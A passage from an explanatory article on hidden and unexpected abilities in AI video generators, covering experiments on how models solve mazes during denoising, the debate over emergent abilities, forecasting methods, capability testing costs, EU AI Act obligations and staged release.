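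The researchers then tried strengthening the signal for "blue" inside the network and, separately, giving numbers in the prompt for a stronger blue than the user wanted. Both methods worked in every run after about 6,000 steps. So for about 2,000 steps, the models could draw small blue circles but did not do so when asked normally.

Earlier versions of the network lacked a working link between the prompt and the skill. The researchers took the part of the fully trained network that processes the prompt and put it into these earlier versions. They could then follow the normal prompt if they came from about the point in training when the two tricks had begun to work, or later.

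Incomplete captions made the problem worse. When half the captions for red triangles left out the word "red", the model tended to treat redness as part of being a triangle. Exaggerating the colour still produced blue triangles in every run after about 1,000 steps, while the normal prompt failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps. This may matter for video generators, because their captions can't mention everything in a clip. If a caption describes a car turning but not the arrow beside it, the model has less help connecting the two.

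The researchers found a similar gap with photos of faces. One model's training set had no women wearing hats, and after 2 million training steps the model still did not produce one when asked in the normal way. It did produce one when the researchers changed the signals inside the network.

Park and colleagues suggest that large generators have hidden abilities too, but acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from artificial pictures. Veo 3's results on the symmetry test fit this idea, since its success rate on random patterns differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompt wordings. But some wordings may describe the task less clearly or ask for something harder to animate, so the difference doesn't prove that Veo 3, like the small models, has abilities that some prompts fail to bring out.

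### Solving a puzzle while removing noise

None of this explains how a generator solves a maze. *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, by Wang and colleagues, argues that the model works through the problem across the denoising steps ("chain-of-steps"), rather than frame by frame, as the chain-of-frames idea holds.

They looked at what the network would produce if it stopped early. Moving the noisy draft $x_t$ the rest of the way along the network's estimated direction $v$ gives a preview of the finished clip:

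$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

In a maze, early previews showed a robot taking both the upper and the lower route. Over the next steps, the upper route faded and the lower one became solid. When the task was to put a plant on a shelf, four faint paths appeared, one for each level. When an object had to rotate, the previews showed it at several angles at once. The researchers found such alternatives in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected. Most of the others were simple tasks in which the model went straight to an answer.

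Faint alternatives can appear in a preview even if the model isn't reasoning. Training penalises the squared error, so the network's best output for an uncertain draft is roughly the average of all the clean clips that would fit it. If two routes are equally likely, the preview should show both at half strength, even if the model then picks one at random. If the correct route survived more often than its share of the early previews would predict, that would be evidence of problem-solving.

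Wang and colleagues reply that the alternatives, unlike ordinary blur, are sensible answers to the task, and that they are more common in a model with extra training on reasoning problems than in ordinary video generators. The first point doesn't answer the objection, because an average of sensible clips would also contain sensible alternatives. The second is better evidence, but training on mazes would also lead a model to treat more routes as plausible.

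They also report cases in which the early preview was wrong and a later one was right. In one, a set of rotated cubes was missing a cube until later steps. Newman and colleagues saw less of this in mazes, where the route in the preview at step 5 already matched the final one for the vast majority of starting noises. Their models did not have the extra training, which may explain the difference.

### Adding noise and swapping layers

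To test the two explanations, Wang and colleagues damaged the video during generation, either by replacing every frame with random noise at a single denoising step or by replacing a single frame with noise at every step. Without this damage, the model scored 0.685 on the reasoning test. Noise in every frame at one step cut the score to below 0.3, while noise in one frame at every step lowered it much less.

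The second result is a problem for a strict version of chain-of-frames, in which each frame depends on the one before it, because destroying a frame should then break the chain. The network evidently recovered the lost information from the other frames, which it can do because every step uses all the frames.

The first result is weaker evidence for chain-of-steps because the two kinds of damage are so unequal. Replacing every frame erases all progress so far and leaves the model fewer steps to start again. Any process that builds up an answer over time would be set back by this. A fairer comparison would add the same total noise in both versions, or stop earlier frames from using information from later ones and see whether the model could still solve the puzzles.

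The damage had the greatest effect around steps 20 to 30 of 50. The researchers think the model's answer is nearly fixed by then, with little time left to reach another.

The researchers also examined the network's 40 layers, which process the draft one after another within each step. The early layers responded mostly to the background and the overall layout. From about the tenth layer on, activity concentrated on the objects named in the prompt. To test whether this activity affected the result, the researchers ran the model on two scenes with different arrangements of objects, such as a cat and a bicycle, and copied the contents of a single layer from one run into the other. Swapping a middle layer was often enough to make the model pick the wrong object, while swapping an early or late one seldom was. The pattern held for ten pairs of objects. These results show quite well where the model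 chooses an object, but that choice is much simpler than planning a route.

Averaging the middle layers of three runs during the first step raised the score from 0.685 to 0.716, while averaging the early layers raised it only to 0.688. This fits the idea that the middle layers matter most, but the difference is small, and the score fell to 0.675 with six runs.

Two further tests complicate the argument. When the researchers cut the number of frames from about 100 to 17, the score fell only to 0.663, but it fell to 0.619 with five frames and 0.581 with essentially one. The network therefore seems to use the frames as working space, even if it doesn't go through them in order. The researchers also cut the number of denoising steps from 50 to four, using an add-on that speeds up the model. The score fell to 0.605, so the model kept most of its ability with less than a tenth of the steps. Some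 of that loss may have come from halving the strength of the reasoning add-on, which the researchers did in the same test. If solving a puzzle required a long series of steps, the score should have fallen much further, unless the faster model had learned to do the same work in fewer, larger steps.

### How far the findings extend

Most of these results come from one model, a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training on reasoning problems. That training nearly doubled its score, and the model may have learned part of its maze-solving method from it. The findings are therefore better evidence of how a video model can solve puzzles than of how an unmodified one does.

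Wang and colleagues also show alternatives appearing and fading in a similar way in examples from Wan 2.1 and LTX 2.3, a model from another developer. Both models had received the same kind of extra training. Averaging the middle layers of three runs also raised the score slightly, from 0.59 to 0.61 for Wan 2.1 and from 0.52 to 0.53 for LTX 2.3. The researchers did not report the noise and layer-swapping experiments for either model. Newman and colleagues' results with unmodified models support the narrower claim that a route forms early in denoising.

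Veo 3 also denoises all its frames together, so something similar probably happens in it. Checking this would require the model's intermediate outputs, which Google doesn't provide. Outsiders don't know whether Gemini Omni Flash uses denoising steps at all.

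## Predicting and testing what a released model can do

Customers keep finding abilities in video generators that developers' pre-release tests missed, partly because customers try far more prompts than any test team could.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 reveals a particular ability. If a team tries 2,000 varied prompts, its chance of seeing the ability at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{2000} \approx 0.02$$

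or 2%. Customers made more than 40 million Veo 3 videos in seven weeks, according to the technology site Thurrott. At the same rate, about 400 of those videos would show the ability.

Two thousand prompts is a realistic number, since the quality tests in Google's model card for Veo 3 used 1,885. A team would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the ability. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* gives a price of $3.20 for an eight-second Veo 3.1 clip, so 300,000 clips would cost about $960,000. A developer running its own model would pay less.

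The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same small chance of revealing the ability, whoever writes it, and that the prompts are independent. But testers who look for strange uses might be ten times as likely as customers to reveal it with each prompt, which would raise their overall chance of finding it from 2% to 18%. Testers who only check picture quality would probably do worse than customers. Customers also copy each other, so their 40 million videos contain far fewer distinct ideas.

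Users can't discover some abilities until the product accepts the right kind of input. Customers made nearly all of those 40 million videos from text alone, so almost none could have shown that Veo 3 follows instructions drawn on a picture.

Somebody must also notice the ability and report it. Suppose one in 50 customers who get such a video realise that it shows something new, and one in ten of those tell anyone. Each of the 400 videos then has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a report, and the chance of at least one report is 55%. These rates are invented, but at rates like these an ability could appear hundreds of times and still go unreported.

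### The dispute over sudden abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can only partly predict a model's abilities before building it. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its data, falls along a smooth curve as developers train larger models on more data. Developers can work out this curve from small models and extend it to large ones.

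Individual abilities improve less regularly with model size than overall performance does. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare individual abilities to daily weather and overall performance to seasonal averages, which are easier to predict.

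Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They use "emergent" in the narrow sense, for abilities that appear only in larger models. On one test of word meanings, called Word in Context, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the redesign GPT-3's developers had proposed. So even people who had studied the failure misjudged what a larger model would do.

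In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump in a model's ability. For example, suppose a maze takes ten moves and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If a test gives credit only for a complete solution, the model's success rate will be $p^{10}$.

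| Accuracy per move | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per move rises steadily from 50% to 80% seems to make little progress at solving mazes. The next 15 points raise its score from 11% to 60%, so it appears to have suddenly learned to solve them. This calculation treats moves as independent, which real moves aren't, because one wrong turn can put the model in a dead end. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same assumption about the digits of a sum, and say that it is false but reproduces the published jumps fairly well.

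Small tests can exaggerate the effect. A model that solves 1% of mazes has about a 60% chance of solving none in a set of 50, which would make it look unable to solve mazes.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. The sudden improvement became gradual when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and even the small models did better than chance when they used more test problems. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores. By choosing a strict enough score, they made image networks appear to gain an ability suddenly too.

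Wei and colleagues had already accepted that such scoring can hide gradual progress, but they thought this did not fully explain sudden jumps in scores, because multiple-choice tests show them too. Schaeffer and colleagues also count multiple choice as all-or-nothing, since a model's answer changes from wrong to right once the correct option becomes the most probable.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested that reply by measuring the probability that models gave to the right option, which can rise gradually even while the answer stays wrong. On two large multiple-choice tests, performance still began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every jump. A developer could watch for that level in later models, but would first have to train a model whose loss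 fell below it.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that gradual scores remove some of the jumps and leave others. In some experiments, models trained from different random starting points fell into two groups instead of clustering around an average, so a smooth average could hide sudden changes in individual models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several gradual measures at once. But those measures, such as word length and vocabulary, describe the text a model produces and are weak evidence of which tasks it can do.

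Scoring therefore explains many sudden abilities, but probably not all. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the rest are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Forecasting with hints

The newest work, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), gave language models different amounts of help with each problem on a hard test, so that even small models scored above zero. In one version, the prompt included the first part of a worked solution. In another, it included the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influenced the choice of each word.

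Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their formula is

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of the computation used in training and $H$ is the amount of help. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the three $\beta$s are numbers chosen to fit the results from small models. Setting $H$ to zero and $C$ to the size of a planned model gives a forecast of how that model will do without help. The full formula also allows for a minimum and a maximum score.

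In the main example, the researchers used small models to forecast the school arithmetic score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the large model's actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the typical forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The researchers concentrated on tests that small models fail, where ordinary forecasts have the least information.

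Someone could probably adapt this method to video generators by drawing the first part of the route on a maze. But the forecast would need several models that differ only in scale, and few developers release such a set. Developers also haven't published the sizes of most of the newest video generators.

### Abilities nobody thought to measure

All these methods require a test of the ability being predicted. A developer can extend a curve of maze scores from small models to large ones, but only after somebody has thought of giving mazes to a video generator. Before July 2025, Google had no obvious reason to measure how well a model followed notes written on a picture. Even if every ability improved smoothly, a developer would miss the ones it wasn't measuring.

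Wei and colleagues write that researchers probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can do from a prompt. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone provides the right input. They give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. The game's developers had trained the model further for role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject. People can miss a video generator's abilities in the same way. If they only see a product for making clips, they have no reason to think the model can also trace edges.

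Veo 2 showed an early sign of maze-solving ability, solving small mazes on roughly 1.5% of attempts. At that rate, it had a 47% chance of solving none of the 50 mazes in Wiedemer and colleagues' test if Google had given it one attempt at each. Ten attempts per maze would probably have revealed the ability before Veo 3 came out. Those 500 clips would cost $1,600 at Veo 3.1's price.

### What an evaluator can do

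The most direct way to find unknown abilities is open-ended exploration, in which testers work without a fixed list of expected results. Exploration can still be systematic: Wiedemer and colleagues worked through dozens of computer vision tasks that already had names and often standard tests. At $3.20 each, the 744 videos in their informal test would cost about $2,400, and all the videos in the study about $59,000. Cost was hardly an obstacle for a company the size of Google, but someone had to think of running the tests.

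Exploration also takes staff time, because people have to watch the results. A language model could reduce this work by suggesting tasks and judging the videos, but AI judges sometimes overlook obvious mistakes. The search is also limited to what the testers or the language model can imagine. Bringing in people from other fields, such as animators, surgeons and fraud investigators, would probably help more than asking the same team for many more prompts.

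Testing several input formats can reveal abilities that text prompts cannot, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, which allows 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 combinations, counting only how many files of each kind a user uploads. Testing each combination with twenty prompts would take 3,200 videos and still cover very little of what the files might contain or what a user might ask the model to do with them. Evaluators should also try leaving inputs out, as Pan Tianhong did when he gave Seedance 2.0 an image of a face but no voice recording.

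For each task, evaluators should report how often a single attempt succeeds, how often at least one of many attempts succeeds, and how often guessing would succeed. The rate over many attempts is more useful for judging misuse, because a fraudster who needs one convincing video can generate several and discard the rest.

Testers can miss an ability if they try a prompt only a few times, but each extra attempt adds to the cost. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 failures in a row, or $960 worth of Veo 3.1 videos for a single prompt. Hints might reduce the number of attempts needed to compare models. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, one attempt with a hint ranked similar language models as accurately as five attempts without one.

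Researchers tested Wan 2.5's exam answers with the prompt rewriter on and off. Running each test both ways roughly doubles the cost. Developers can do this even for commercial models. They should repeat the test after changing the rewriter, because a new rewriter could add an ability to the product without any change to the video network. Turning the rewriter off can make a model look worse than it is, since the network may depend on long, detailed prompts.

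Finally, evaluators should repeat old tests when somebody finds a better way to prompt, such as redrawing puzzles as photos. Repeating the ball-and-ramp test, with ten videos for each of 100 puzzles, costs about $3,200. The evaluator also needs access to the old model, and Sora 2 is no longer available. Even a repeated test can't show what a model could do with prompting methods that nobody has invented yet.

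### What a current model card reports

Google's May 2026 model card for Gemini Omni Flash contained no capability scores. Google DeepMind wrote that it would share results for video generation, video editing and image generation when it gave developers and business customers access. By then, the model was already available in the Gemini app, YouTube and Flow.

The card describes safety testing in which specialists from outside the development team looked for weaknesses and automated tests did the same on a larger scale. Google considered both deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent use. But these tests check the model against safety policies and intended results, so a tester who found that it could solve a new kind of puzzle might have no reason to record it. The card does not mention a search for unknown abilities, although Google may have done one without publishing it.

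Google's restriction on changing people's speech in existing videos shows that a developer can find an ability and withhold it before customers use it, at least when the ability is close to what the product was built to do.

Google has since offered the model to developers as a preview, the stage at which it had promised to share scores. The model card lists audio as an input, but according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, the preview supports only text, images and video. An evaluator who used only the preview would miss any ability that depends on uploaded audio.

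### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's guidelines on these rules generally treat a text-to-video model as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission says that developers typically use about this much computation to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. Wan 2.1 has 14 billion parameters, so it very probably qualifies as general-purpose.

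The guidelines are not legally binding, and they allow exceptions for models that are not general enough. The Google DeepMind study shows Veo 3 doing dozens of different tasks, which makes it harder for a developer to argue under that exception that a video generator does only one thing.

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built the models, publish a summary of the training content, and tell companies that build on the models about their capabilities and limitations. The summary could help outsiders judge whether an ability was unplanned, but it is unlikely to include details such as how many clips show people drawing arrows on pictures. These duties don't require providers to look for abilities they don't know about.

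The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", a category it associates with the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, 100 times the first threshold. The Commission can also add models to the category. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

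The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet these obligations. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", which is close to a search for unplanned capabilities. However, the testing is meant to improve understanding of systemic risks, so developers need not look for harmless capabilities such as solving mazes.

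The Code also asks developers to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback, paying people who report problems, watching public forums and social media, and supporting independent research. A company that followed social media would quickly have seen the clips of Veo 3 following written notes. Developers must also give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions, and normally to versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

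The Code also requires developers to leave a safety margin in case their evaluations did not bring out everything a model can do, and to run lighter tests at chosen points, which can depend on time or on how many people have access. An example framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, turns these rules into a plan that a developer could adopt. It combines open-ended testing with the best available elicitation methods, so that developers don't underestimate their models.

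The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it commits only the developers who sign it. Those who don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the law. The experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Their examples of the most advanced models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which is a video generator.

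It is unclear whether any current video generator falls under these stricter rules. Google's model card for Gemini Omni Flash lists the chips and software used in training but not the amount of computation. A model that combines a video generator with an advanced language model seems more likely to pass the threshold than one trained only to make clips. The Act does not require open-ended testing of a model below the threshold, even though such a model could have an unplanned ability such as generating a person's real voice from a photo.

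The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Veo 3 and Wan 2.2 came out before that cutoff, so the later deadline probably applies to them.

### Releasing a model in stages

The Code lists staged access as one possible safeguard. A developer can first give a model to a limited group, watch what they do with it, and expand access if nothing worrying turns up. ByteDance's small-scale test of Seedance 2.0 supports this approach, because Pan's discovery led to restrictions before the official launch.

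A small first stage can easily miss a rare ability, however. If 1,000 people make 50 videos each, an ability that appears once in 100,000 prompts has a 39% chance of showing up at least once. With 10,000 people, the chance is above 99%, but ten times as many people could then misuse it.

The choice of testers also affects what testing finds. If Seedance 2.0 reproduced Pan's voice because it had learned from his videos, testers who had never appeared online would not have discovered this, however many photos they uploaded. A useful first group would include people with different jobs, languages and amounts of public footage.

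Letting the public explore a model also has benefits. Users bring problems from their own work and hobbies that a test team would not think of, and many of their discoveries are useful. The hobbyists who experimented with Wan worked out settings for still images that Alibaba had not published. A long delay before release would also keep useful tools from people because of abilities that may turn out to be harmless, and the developer could lose customers to competitors that release sooner.

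But relying on users to find a model's capabilities shifts some of the risk to people who did not agree to take part, such as a person whose face appears in a fake ransom video. Public reports will also tend to overrepresent harmless and entertaining abilities, because someone who finds a new way to commit fraud has good reason to keep quiet about it.

Developers can rely less on volunteers by searching their records for unusual prompts, with privacy protections, and by offering rewards for reports of unexpected abilities as well as security flaws. In the earlier example, one in ten people who noticed the ability reported it, and the chance of at least one report was 55%. If rewards persuaded half of those who noticed to report it, that chance would rise to 98%.

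Open-weight models make the choice harder. Publishing the weights gives outsiders the best means of testing a model, but the developer can't take the weights back if somebody finds a dangerous ability. The Code suggests withholding them at first, which would let the developer watch how people use the model on its own servers before deciding whether to publish the weights.
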